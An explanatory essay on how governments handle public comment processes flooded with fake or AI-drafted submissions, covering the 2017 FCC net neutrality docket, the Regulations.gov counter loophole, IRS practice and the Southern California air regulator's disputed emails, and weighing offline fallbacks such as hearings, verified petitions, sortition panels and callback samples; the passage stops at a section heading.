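# Offline fallbacks for public comment processes flooded with synthetic input

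## What public comment is for and what a flood does to it

Public comment lets anyone give officials their views on a proposed law or regulation before the officials decide. In the United States, federal agencies take written comments on the rules they propose, state legislative committees hear testimony on bills, and city councils give residents a couple of minutes each at a microphone. Much of this now happens online.

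Moving public comment online made it easier both to take part and to fake participation. Software can write thousands of plausible messages in an afternoon, each worded differently, and file them under made-up names or the names of real people who know nothing about it. Synthetic input means comments that software writes, or that somebody sends in the name of people who did not write or approve them. A flood is a surge of comments too large, or too doubtful in origin, for the receiving body to handle normally. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collected 84 potential cases of flooding across 11 jurisdictions, most of them the work of language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT.

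Some governments have responded by going offline. They bring people back to in-person meetings, accept only signatures that a clerk can check, or consult a group of residents chosen by lot. Whether any of this helps depends on what the comments were supposed to do.

### Two uses of a comment

Suppose a state ferry agency proposes to drop the 10 p.m. sailing to an island of 5,000 people. Fifty islanders send comments to the docket, the file in which the agency collects everything on the proposal, with 30 against the cut and 20 for it. One of the 30, a nurse, points out that the late shift at the mainland hospital ends at 9:30 and that a dozen of the staff live on the island, which the agency didn't know. Her comment supplies a fact, and it would be just as useful if nobody else had written. The 30 to 20 split instead gives officials a rough idea of how many people care and which side they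 are on.

Comments used as a source of facts depend much less on the sender than comments used as a head count. The agency can call the hospital to confirm the shift times, whoever wrote the letter, but it cannot confirm a head count without knowing that the people counted exist. Some facts fall in between because they depend on who is speaking. For example, "I can't get home from dialysis on the earlier boat" is evidence only if a patient wrote it.

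### Rules and bills

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the procedure for most federal rules. An agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, with its legal authority and the substance of the proposal. It then takes "written data, views, or arguments" from "interested persons". It may also hold a hearing, but a hearing cannot replace written comment. After considering the submissions, the agency issues the final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The procedure does not cover military matters, grants or benefits, and an agency can skip it for good cause.

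The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not mention answering comments. *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment, notes that the duty to respond to significant comments developed mostly in the lower courts. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court (2024) voted five to four to block enforcement of an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on ozone pollution, and the justices split largely over whether the EPA had answered its commenters. A flood therefore hurts a federal agency even when every message in it is junk, because staff must still check for any sound point that, if missed, could lead a court to block the rule.

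Good points do get through. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, gathered 42.3 million comments on federal rules and used language models to match the claims in them to the provisions that agencies later rewrote. Agencies copied wording straight from about 11% of the matched comments on provisions they modified, and from 26% of those on provisions they added. (Human readers who checked a sample of the supposed copies upheld 80% of them.)

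The number of comments seems to matter much less. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) split EPA rules into single obligations, such as a deadline or a threshold, and looked at which ones changed between the draft and the final text. Obligations that drew at least one opposing comment changed 62.3% of the time, and those that drew at least one supporting comment changed 68.3% of the time, a gap small enough to be chance. Obligations that five or more people addressed changed more often than the rest, 69.0% against 51.5%, but within any one rulemaking the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. Fan and Yao suggest that comments may act partly as a signal of where to look. Their comparison of opposing and supporting comments is loose, since an obligation that drew both counts in both groups. Still, it gives little reason to expect that ten thousand letters against a clause will remove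 it. According to the *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, the process "is not a vote".

People still disagree about whether the number of comments should influence an agency's decision. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, expressly left the question out of *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), and two of its senior fellows attached opposing statements. Richard Pierce argued that the tally cannot measure public opinion and should play no part in a decision, and that people manufacture comments because they mistakenly believe rulemaking is a vote. Nina Mendelson agreed that it is not a vote, but replied that Congress often hands agencies questions of value, such as how to weigh recreation against mining on public land, and that ordinary people's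 views are relevant to those questions. She would have an agency treat a large volume of comments as a "yellow flag" and investigate what lies behind it. Her best example is a Coast Guard plan for live-fire zones in the Great Lakes, which the service thought posed minimal risk and eventually abandoned. She wrote that serious public comment would have revealed the resistance to the plan.

If Pierce is right, a faked head count only wastes an agency's time, because the count was worthless to begin with. If Mendelson is right, it can lead the agency to respond to resistance that does not exist, or to start ignoring real resistance.

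Legislators have no such reservations about counting. In Washington State, whose legislature is unusually open, a committee hearing starts with a staff briefing, then the bill's sponsor may speak, followed by the public. According to the Washington State Legislature's *How to testify at a committee meeting*, most meetings last no more than two hours, and the chair may cut testimony short. People can testify in person or by video, and can send written testimony until 24 hours after the meeting starts. The legislature's *House Committee Sign In* page also offers a much easier option, the sign-in, which lets visitors have their position for or against the bill noted in the record without testifying.

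Cornfield reported in *Remote participation now firmly embedded in WA Legislature* that the 2025 session drew about 1.2 million sign-ins and some 22,000 requests to speak. At one Senate hearing on a property tax bill, 308 people signed up to testify and 45,174 signed in without testifying, 42,865 of them opposed. Republicans had rallied residents to sign in against the bill. Cornfield found that organisations cite such totals to support their case and that lawmakers ask for them as a further gauge of opinion. The committee therefore relies most on comment as a count of opinion, which is the use that is easiest to fake.

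### Four kinds of flood

ACUS sorted troublesome comments into mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed. Now that language models are an everyday writing aid, "computer-generated" covers both a pensioner who asked a chatbot for help with a letter and a script that files comments with no person behind them. It is more useful to sort comments by who stands behind them, into form letters from real people, AI-drafted comments from real people, impersonation (filing under a real person's name without that person's consent) and comments from invented people.

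Go back to the ferry. Suppose that in each case 1,000 extra comments arrive, all against the cut.

| What arrives | Tally, against–for | Islanders who really commented | Different texts to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 30–20 | 50 | 50 |
| Form letters | 1,030–20 | 1,050 | 51 |
| AI-drafted comments | 1,030–20 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Impersonation | 1,030–20 | 50 | up to 1,050 |
| Invented people | 1,030–20 | 50 | up to 1,050 |

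The tally is the same in all four floods, which is the trouble with tallies.

The form letters come from a mass comment campaign, an organised drive that gets many people to send the same or similar text. Software groups the copies into one, so the nurse's fact stays easy to find. The head count becomes less reliable, even though nobody lied and a fifth of the island did sign, because the people who want the cut had no organiser. The original 30 to 20 split already had self-selection bias, which arises when officials hear only from people who chose to come forward.

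The head count is no worse with AI-drafted comments than with form letters, since the same 1,000 islanders sent them. But the search for facts suffers. Each islander has asked a chatbot for a letter, so every text is different and the grouping software finds nothing to group. At five minutes per letter, the extra reading takes one clerk more than two working weeks. Some letters will also confidently state a passenger figure that isn't based on any count, and somebody has to check it. All of this is lawful. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months, pointed out that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that the commenter be a person, regardless of who or what drafted the text.

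Spangher and colleagues had five language models comment on 558 proposed rules. The comments sounded right, but only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a claim that some real commenter had made. Of GPT-5 mini's claims, 0.8% drew on experience and 60% were about procedure, compared with 5.8% and 16% of human claims. These models are well behind today's best, and they had no real person's story to work from. A nurse who tells her chatbot about her hospital shift will get it into the letter, but a sender who types only "write that I'm against this" will add only to the volume of comments.

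Impersonation mainly makes the head count unreliable. Somebody has copied 1,000 islanders' names from a customer list, and some of those people may favour the cut they now appear to oppose. Checking the names against the electoral roll finds nothing wrong, because everyone on the list exists and lives on the island. The agency can detect the impersonation with a callback sample, in which it contacts randomly selected commenters and asks whether they sent the comment. If it reached 30 of the 1,050 named commenters, it should expect 28 or 29 to say they did not.

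Invented people also ruin the head count. A ferry agency serving one island can catch them immediately with the same roll, since none of the 1,000 names is on it. But a federal agency must hear any "interested person", and no roll of those people exists. Nor will anyone complain of being impersonated, because the commenters aren't real. Their comments can also describe invented circumstances, such as needing dialysis or working nights, which add false facts to the record.

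The 2017 federal docket on net neutrality drew some 22 million comments, many under false names. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) later concluded that such submissions were no crisis for the regulatory state, partly because agencies weigh what a comment contains, and fake comments then contained very little. The Brookings essay, co-written by someone who had worked on the same research, already pointed out that language models undermine this reasoning, because fakes could now include what looks like evidence. Once staff can no longer tell good comments from bad, they may start to discount them all.

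An agency can use its own models to read a flood of comments, and at least seven federal agencies report using AI on them. This handles the volume but doesn't establish who sent each comment. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida worries that rulemaking could end up as machines "speaking" with other machines, with no official having thought hard about any of it.

### What an offline channel proves

An offline channel is a way of taking part whose entry depends on something that software cannot multiply, such as a body in a room, a name on an official roll or an invitation drawn by lot. A fallback is a switch to such a channel, in place of the online one or beside it, when officials no longer trust the online one. There are four main sorts:

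- An in-person hearing admits whoever turns up and lets them speak to the officials who will decide.
- A verified petition is one whose signatures a clerk checks against an official roll or identity record.
- A sortition panel is a group of residents whom organisers choose by lot, usually balancing age, sex, place and education, to study a question and give advice.
- A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people twice, before and after they read balanced material, discuss it and question experts.

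These methods prove different things. A meeting of 200 people in the island's school hall proves that 200 real people cared enough to come, though some may not live on the island. A thousand signatures that match the island's roll show that the names belong to constituents, the people the decision governs. Forty islanders drawn by lot show roughly what the island as a whole would think, which a meeting or petition can't, as long as not too many of those invited refused. They don't show how many of the other 4,960 are angry.

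"Offline" therefore describes how participants are admitted, and has little to do with whether they meet in person. A panel or poll held entirely by video can count as offline, because its organisers recruit members by lot and nobody can get a seat by using extra email addresses. Live video testimony in Washington does not count, because anyone who registers in time receives a link.

Five tests help compare the channels. Authenticity is whether the person named is real and meant to say this. Representativeness is how closely the people heard resemble the people affected, and a hall full of authentic islanders can still be very unrepresentative.

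Exclusion concerns who cannot take part. Friction is any effort, fee or step that makes taking part harder, and according to *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* it deters poorer and less digitally able people most. Travel to the capital is also friction, and Washington State began taking remote testimony partly so that people in Spokane, on the far side of the state, would not have to go to Olympia.

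Cost and speed make up a single test, because a committee that votes on Thursday cannot use a panel that reports in the spring. The last test is resistance to being faked, judged by what a determined opponent would need to add one more false voice. Online, this takes almost no money or effort. At an in-person hearing, it takes a bus fare and perhaps a day's pay. On a petition, the opponent must forge a line that a clerk may or may not catch, and on a panel they must rig the draw that selects its members.

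## The 2017 net neutrality docket and federal practice since

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the Obama-era rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office spent years tracing them and published its findings in May 2021. Nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to an Associated Press account of those findings (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

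| Who sent them | Position | Number | Whose names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for a broadband-industry group | For repeal | 8.5 million | Real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old student in California | Against repeal | 7.7 million | Invented people |
| Unknown | Against repeal | 1.6 million | Fake names, many with addresses abroad |
| Everyone else | Both | A little over 4 million | Their own, as far as anyone knows |

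The industry's fake comments used real people's names, while the student's used invented ones. Fake comments against repeal outnumbered those for it by about 800,000, so the industry did not get the lead it paid for.

### Fifty cents a comment

The money came from Broadband for America, a group whose website lists AT&T, Comcast and the main cable, wireless and telecom trade associations as members. It hired a lobbying firm, which hired lead generators, marketing companies that collect people's contact details and sell them to advertisers. According to MediaPost, people had typed in their names and addresses to enter online sweepstakes or claim gift cards and other benefits.

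Six lead generators hired to sign up supporters instead copied names and addresses they already held and falsely told their client that these people had agreed to join the campaign. One firm used records stolen in a data breach and posted online. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

The campaign cost $4.2 million, or 49 cents for each of its 8.5 million comments (47 cents if the letters to Congress are included). Each comment was supposed to have a real person's consent, and finding somebody who cares about broadband regulation, explaining the issue and getting a yes would surely cost more than half a dollar. The attorney general's office said the organisers had ignored red flags, and the price looks like one of them. Copying a name from a list costs almost nothing, so the firms could keep most of the fee.

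The fake comments in 2017 were made without language models. Each needed only a name, an address and some text. Marketing lists supplied the names and addresses, though the student did not need a list. The text could be a stock paragraph because the agency was not going to call the sender. Language models have reduced the cost of the text, which was already the cheapest part of a fake comment.

Language models make fake comment campaigns harder to detect. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, an essay published the same month as the attorney general's findings, Farrell and Schneier argued that investigators detected the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that artificial intelligence would soon produce genuine-seeming comments in bulk. Investigators can spot stock text when thousands of copies appear under different names, but a model can write 8.5 million comments with no sentence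 in common, and investigators would then have to start from the senders.

New York's investigators also had the campaign's internal documents, which showed that the organisers wanted the appearance of "widespread grassroots support" to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. An ordinary federal agency running a comment period has no such documents and little time to look for them. Reporters had uncovered part of this earlier. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* noted that the findings echoed the outlet's own 2019 investigation.

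### Who paid

Three of the lead generators settled with the attorney general's office in 2021. Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, React2Media $550,000 and Opt-Intelligence $150,000. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality Rollback* (2021) attributes more than 5.3 million fake comments to the three companies. In 2023, six years after the comments were filed, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay a combined $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

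The six firms therefore owed about $5.0 million, or 59 cents for each fake comment in the docket, ten cents more than each comment cost the campaign. The difference shrinks if their similar work for other campaigns is counted, since Fluent and React2Media had used the same scheme to target other agencies and elected officials. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported that some of the lead generators had sent more than a million comments and messages in other federal rulemakings and in petitions to federal and state officials.

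The broadband companies paid no penalty. The attorney general's office found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud, and so it "has not found that these parties violated New York law", as quoted by Law&Crime. It called the group's conduct troubling and criticised the campaign for hiding the industry's involvement. The outcome suggests that a company seeking a large volume of comments can leave the legal risk with the last contractor if the chain of contractors is long enough.

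The FCC voted three to two to repeal the rules in December 2017, long before any of this came out, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* in 2019. The agency had no legal duty to separate real commenters from fake ones before it acted, because rulemaking is not a vote and an agency doesn't have to respond separately to a stock paragraph that makes no new argument.

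### Keep the channel open, ignore the number

Since 2017, federal agencies have continued to keep the online channel open to all and to give the number of comments no official weight, while looking for better ways to sort the comments.

The main guidance is a 2021 recommendation from ACUS. ACUS accepts that computer-generated and falsely attributed comments probably tell an agency little, but says that widespread participation is not itself a problem and that agencies should "cast a wide net". It advises that an agency can group duplicates with software, post one example of a form letter instead of thousands of copies, report how many copies came in, and flag computer-generated comments.

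That last piece of advice is now outdated. In 2021, a computer-generated comment meant one that software both wrote and submitted, and staff cannot tell such a comment from a letter that AI drafted for a real person just by reading them.

*OIRA Takes Steps to Modernize Regulatory Comment Process* (Edwards, 2024) reported that the White House office that reviews regulations took up the same three kinds of comment in November 2024. ACUS returned to the subject in April 2026. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) listed "Processing Public Comments in Rulemaking" among six projects for which ACUS wanted consultants, with a formal recommendation as the goal. On 26 October 2026, ACUS published a request for information on how agencies process comments.

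Congress has a bill on the subject too. In the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Higgins of Louisiana as H.R. 9643, was before the Oversight Committee in July 2026. It would make four main changes:

- An agency would check, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human being is submitting each online comment.
- It would label mass comments, meaning large organised batches of identical or substantively identical text.
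- It could post one sample of a mass comment, marked with the number of copies received.
- Within a year it would adopt a policy on how it posts and considers mass and computer-generated comments.

The bill describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process" and leaves agencies free to weigh them as they do now. It does not address falsely attributed comments, the third of ACUS's categories, which made up nearly half the fakes in 2017. A test for a human at the keyboard would have slowed the student's script, but it would not have stopped a marketing firm with a list of names and a few clerks, because such a test does not verify that the person submitting a comment is the one named on the form.

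The definition of a computer-generated comment covers any comment whose substance comes primarily from software, so a real islander's AI-drafted letter could carry the same label as a fake. The marked sample would also put an official tally next to every form letter, which is odd given the federal policy of not counting comments.

### What happens at the tax agency

In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined public commenting at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO randomly selected ten proposed tax regulations from 231 issued since January 2017. One, on religious exemptions from health coverage rules, got 11,050 comments. The other nine got between 0 and 129, and the median for all ten was 13 or 14. Most rules, then, get few enough comments for one person to read in a morning.

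A 2023 proposal on reporting digital asset transactions has 44,821 comments on Regulations.gov, and another from that year, on a tax credit for clean hydrogen, has 29,989. Reading the digital asset comments at five minutes each would take one person nearly two years of full-time work.

Interest groups had given their members templates for comments on the hydrogen rule, whereas some commenters on the digital assets rule said they had used AI. IRS officials noted that AI-written comments are worded differently even when they make the same point. Other commenters on the digital assets rule complained that people had "spammed" the agency with AI-written text and that their own concerns would get lost.

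IRS officials told GAO that the volume of comments had not substantially changed their timetable and that they had enough staff at the time. The agency has software that finds near-duplicates, which helped with the digital asset rule, but it has used the software on only about five proposed regulations. Uploading the comments and setting up accounts can take longer than reading the comments by hand. The agency has no way to identify AI-written comments and no AI tool for analysing comments. It holds that every unique comment needs consideration, whether a person or AI wrote it.

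GAO recommended that the IRS write a policy on mass and AI-written comments. The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, disagreed, saying that its guidelines already reflect extensive experience and are "intentionally non-prescriptive". GAO answered that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on such comments.

The IRS also has an offline channel, which shows how limited such a channel can be. The agency will hold a public hearing on a proposed regulation if anyone asks. It held 80 between March 2017 and February 2026, about nine a year, at its headquarters in Washington, with an audio-only telephone line for people elsewhere. At the hearing that GAO's staff observed in July 2025, on how to tax cloud computing transactions, two members of the public spoke, neither in person. One had planned to attend but ran into travel delays.

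The hearing worked fairly well as a source of facts. Five officials listened and asked questions, and the IRS's senior reviewer said the answers had helped. When one speaker raised a possible effect on real estate investment trusts, officials could follow up immediately, which no written docket allows.

The IRS does not record or transcribe its hearings. It encourages speakers to file their comments on Regulations.gov as well, so a point made in person may reach the official record only if the speaker also submits it online. GAO recommended better virtual access and proper documentation, but Treasury rejected both, citing security and cost. An agency that wanted to fall back on hearings would first need to ensure that what speakers say enters the official record.

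### How many comments is a lot

Whether 30,000 or 45,000 comments is unusual depends on the normal range. Marcum and Paine (2026), who had both read and answered comments in federal jobs, used public copies of the Regulations.gov data to find that range in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*. Their data cover 62,432 rulemaking dockets and 19.77 million published comments. The average is about 317 comments per docket, but this is misleading because a few dockets receive most of the comments and the great majority receive few.

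| Period | Published comments per year |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | about 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | about 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | about 1.52 million |

Volume has grown five- or sixfold from each period to the next. The early figures are unreliable because agencies moved to the site at different speeds. Language models cannot explain any of the jump between the first two periods, because they did not yet exist in usable form. Marcum and Paine attribute the growth to a small number of dockets with very large organised responses, which have become more frequent. Dockets with 100,000 or more comments are still rare.

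These figures exclude the 2017 net neutrality comments because the FCC runs its own comment system. The net neutrality docket alone received more comments than Marcum and Paine found in the entire history of Regulations.gov, so it is a very unusual case to use as a model of a federal flood.

### The half million that wasn't

In the summer of 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) received more than 100,000 comments on its proposed new rules for federal grants, which seemed to show public opinion very clearly. Among other changes, the rules would let political appointees decide which research the government funds. Scientific societies objected strongly, and Eos reported that several of them launched tools to make commenting easier.

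The comment counter on Regulations.gov stood at about 98,900 on 9 July. McKenzie (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics that it had reached 496,769 when the period closed on 13 July. Comments tend to bunch up before a deadline, so the increase alone did not prove that any of them were synthetic.

Both the press and campaign groups publicized the total. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) cited "almost half a million responses" under its headline and reported that opponents were threatening to sue. Campaign groups presented the volume as evidence against the rule in a press release, the Environmental Protection Network's *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026).

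Three days after the comment period closed, two people who study federal data tested the counter. The comment form asked anyone who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person or organisation. Anyone who ticked yes could enter a number up to 999,999, which the site added to the total of comments received. Haddad and Marcum's *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) reports that when they entered the maximum on a Bureau of Land Management notice about wilderness, the count went from 310 in the morning to over a million the next day.

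One person with one attachment could outdo the $4.2 million campaign of 2017 in about nine submissions, without a bot, a stolen name or a language model.

Haddad and Marcum concluded that the real total for the grant rule was probably close to the roughly 50,000 comments OMB had posted by then. That estimate was too low, as OMB has since posted 164,654. Marcum and Haddad (2026) treated the updated figure as the true total in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. The site still shows 496,606 comments received, so about two thirds of that total has no corresponding published comment.

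Some of that gap could be innocent. The Environmental Protection Agency posts one representative letter for each mass campaign, which largely explains why its 2026 rule on protected waters shows 121,798 comments received but only 2,095 posted. Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most of the totals lined up, but a few were implausibly high. A maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada aircraft model showed 656,575 comments received and 4 posted, and a Copyright Office rule about paying royalties online showed 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that anyone had inflated these totals, but they could think of no other explanation.

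The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September and relabelled the count six days later, but it did not correct the old totals.

A researcher who replied under the July post thought the fix might backfire. He had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to contain more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only from groups that were not legitimate organisations, since established groups have a reputation to protect with the agencies they lobby. If legitimate groups can no longer submit a million signatures in one file, he argued, they will send a million people to the website, and officials will have more comments to sort through. He would let registered organisations file in bulk under a tax number. This seems right for form letters, where only the number of signers matters. It would not have helped in 2017,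 because the lead generators that lied were registered companies.

### Are comments votes?

The usual defence of federal practice is that an agency must weigh reasons, and the law gives no weight to the number of comments. On this view, fake comments cannot change a lawful decision because they add to the count without supplying reasons. Defenders conclude that an agency that closed its online channel, or moved to hearings, would shut out real people to solve a problem it doesn't have.

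Much of this argument holds up. Evidence from environmental rules also supports it, since comment volume had little detectable effect once similar rulemakings were compared. Hearings can also draw far fewer people. The IRS heard from tens of thousands of people online about digital assets, but from two at the hearing in its auditorium, both by telephone. An agency that wants only facts and arguments would be foolish to replace online comments with a hearing.

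This argument is weak because it assumes that only the agency uses the comment count. Broadband for America wanted political cover for a chairman who faced public opposition. It was not trying to persuade a court, and it probably did not expect stock paragraphs to sway the FCC's lawyers. Political cover works by influencing journalists, members of Congress and voters, none of whom are bound by the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress also received half a million of the fake letters directly, and legislators openly count messages for and against, as Washington State's sign-ins show.

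A sponsor's willingness to pay for fake comments doesn't prove that they work. Richard Pierce's view that people manufacture comments because they wrongly think rulemaking is a vote would explain the $4.2 million as wasted money. Nobody has shown that the fake comments changed the FCC's decision, and with 9.3 million fakes on the other side, the tally seems unlikely to have done so.

The grant rule is better evidence because its comment count clearly reached people outside the agency. Reporters and campaigners took the total on the site's counter to be the number of comments sent, which Haddad and Marcum thought was a reasonable reading. Tech Policy Press carefully analyzed some 51,000 posted comments, found that about 94% opposed the rule and 16% were form letters, and called the result a verdict on public sentiment. But the result reflects only the views of people who chose to write, after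 scientific societies had spent weeks asking their members to do so.

The padding may have hurt those real opponents most. The docket's 164,654 published comments were about 500 times the average on Regulations.gov, but after July the story was that the half-million count was false. Nobody has established who inflated it. Anyone could have done so, including a supporter of the rule who wanted to discredit its critics.

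Language models also weaken the other half of the defence, that fake comments give no reasons, because a fake can now include invented evidence. An agency that tires of checking this evidence can skip public comment altogether, in a way that looks lawful, by finding "good cause". GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies still use that exception. GAO did not link this to floods of comments, but the exception is easier to defend when nobody trusts the docket.

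An agency can accept facts and arguments online from anyone without much harm. If it also publishes a comment total, people will use it as a poll, so the agency needs some way to check that the people it counts exist, though not necessarily a hearing.

Calling a sample of commenters would have been enough to expose the fake comments in 2017. If the FCC had drawn 100 of the 22 million comments at random and tried to reach the people named, about 39 would have carried the names of real people whom the industry's contractors had impersonated, and those who answered would have said so. About 42 would have come from the student or the unknown sender and had no real person to reach, leaving fewer than 20 others. A clerk could have made the calls in a week, before the FCC made its decision and four years before the attorney general's findings.

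## AI-written emails to the Southern California air regulator

Calling a sample of commenters exposes fakes only if people answer. In 2025, an air pollution regulator in Southern California received more than 20,000 emails opposing a proposal. It doubted some of them and contacted 172 of the named senders, five of whom replied.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Los Angeles, Orange, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. Its board includes city and county politicians. The emails became known as AI-written, but the company behind them denies that AI wrote them, and this remains unsettled.

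### The rules and the vote

Gas furnaces and water heaters give off nitrogen oxides, which form smog. The district spent nearly two years on Rules 1111 and 1121, which would have nudged the market towards electric heat pumps. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers would have had a target of making heat pumps 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and would have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas unit. People could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

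An earlier draft of the rules was stricter, but South Coast AQMD revised it after complaints about cost and consumer choice. In *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that had backed the rules, blamed industry misinformation for weakening them.

Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025, after the emails had arrived, about 250 people attended the board's meeting in person or online, many of them worried about housing costs, according to LAist's *Southern California air quality regulators reject plan*. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee, with no date set for reconsidering them.

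### The consultant and the platform

The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software for advocacy campaigns, in a February 2026 story that also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick had been hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the paper's questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost, and the firm's client list does not show that the gas company paid for it.

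Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had already boasted about the campaign in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns & Elections. Klink said he needed real emails from real voters quickly, and that CiviClick guaranteed its results. When the district amended the rules halfway through the campaign, its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version, so the campaign started again and produced three times as many emails as the first time. If the total of 20,000 covers both rounds, the first brought in about 5,000 and the second about 15,000.

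Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own "database of advocates". That is roughly one email for every 25 people contacted, and the share who wrote is smaller if some sent emails in both rounds. The guarantee deserves scrutiny, as the price of 49 cents a comment did in 2017. A vendor can meet its target honestly but expensively, by contacting people until enough of them agree, or it can be careless about what counts as agreeing.

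Clevinger said in the sponsored interview that "we" conducted the outreach. A few weeks later, when a reporter asked him about a similar flood in North Carolina, he said that his company, CiviClick, "does not run campaigns for anyone" and only supplies the platform.

### What the software did

CiviClick has advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times could not establish how the campaign had used AI, and the company did not answer the paper's questions before publication. Clevinger has since told the paper and Takemura that CiviClick used no AI tools in this campaign. The company also denies sending any email without the person's consent, according to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), QOSHE's repost of a Fast Company article.

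The company says its AI software normally asks a supporter a few questions, such as how a tax increase would affect the family budget, and turns the answers into a letter. The company also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign. If people answered the questions and approved the letters, their comments would be lawful, even though AI drafted them.

The denial is somewhat at odds with the sales pitch. Clevinger told Campaigns & Elections that other platforms push standard form letters, whereas his had produced personalised messages and "individual storytelling". Writing 20,000 individual messages without AI would be a lot of work, though software has long been able to shuffle stock paragraphs and insert names and towns. The pitch was also an advertisement, so it is poor evidence of what the product did.

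### Did the emails decide the vote?

Klink thinks the emails made the difference. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink and CiviClick had a service to sell, and agency staff had just lost a vote on rules they had written.

The board members' explanations of their votes offer some support. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), whose writer watched them give these explanations, notes that many cited concerned citizens. One member, Carlos Rodriguez of Yorba Linda, said that some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town". Some of those constituents may have been only names on an email.

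But the board was also under other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups on his side. The US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. McLaughlin (2025) reports in *Southern California Regulators Reject Plan to Phase Out Gas-Powered Furnaces* that most of the board cited the cost to homeowners and the state's lack of electrical infrastructure. Opponents could have raised both concerns without the emails.

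Clevinger said his side won by one vote, but the tally was seven to five. One switched vote would have produced a tie, and it would have taken two to pass the rules by a majority. Nobody has identified two members whom the emails persuaded. Federal agencies give no weight to the number of comments, but a local politician who explains a vote by pointing to angry constituents has treated that number as evidence.

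### Five answers out of 172

The district's cybersecurity team asked the 172 people whether they had sent a comment or authorised somebody else to send one. Two said yes, and three said they knew nothing about it. The district's spokeswoman told Takemura that these replies were too few to judge the whole batch.

She was right. Three denials are good evidence that somebody misused some names, but very weak evidence of how many. If the five people who replied were a random sample of all the senders, the standard exact method would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 95% for the share of false emails, or about 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails. If only 15% were false, a sample of five would contain three or more false ones about one time in 40, and three or fewer would be equally rare if 95% were false.

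Even that range is too narrow, because the five people were the 3% who chose to reply, not a random sample. The false share of the 172 emails could be anywhere from 2% (3 emails), if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent theirs, to 99% (170 emails), if none had.

People who sent a comment and people whose names were stolen may also differ in how readily they reply. Someone who discovers a forged letter may be angry enough to write back, while a real sender sees no need. The opposite could easily be true, since a real sender recognises the agency's name and someone who never sent a comment may take the message for a scam. The table shows two invented cases, either of which would have produced exactly what the district saw.

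| Among the 172 | Impersonated people who reply | Real senders who reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false, 122 real | 3 (6%) | 2 (1.6%) | 3 of 5 deny |
| 132 false, 40 real | 3 (2.3%) | 2 (5%) | 3 of 5 deny |

The false share is 29% in the first row and 77% in the second, and small differences in who answers are enough to produce that gap.

A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, later contacted people on the list too. The Fast Company article reported that all four he reached denied sending anything. The two efforts can't legitimately be pooled, because the campaigner had a side in the dispute and he too heard only from people he could reach. Pooling them anyway would give seven denials out of nine, with an interval of about 40% to 97%.

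### A callback that would work

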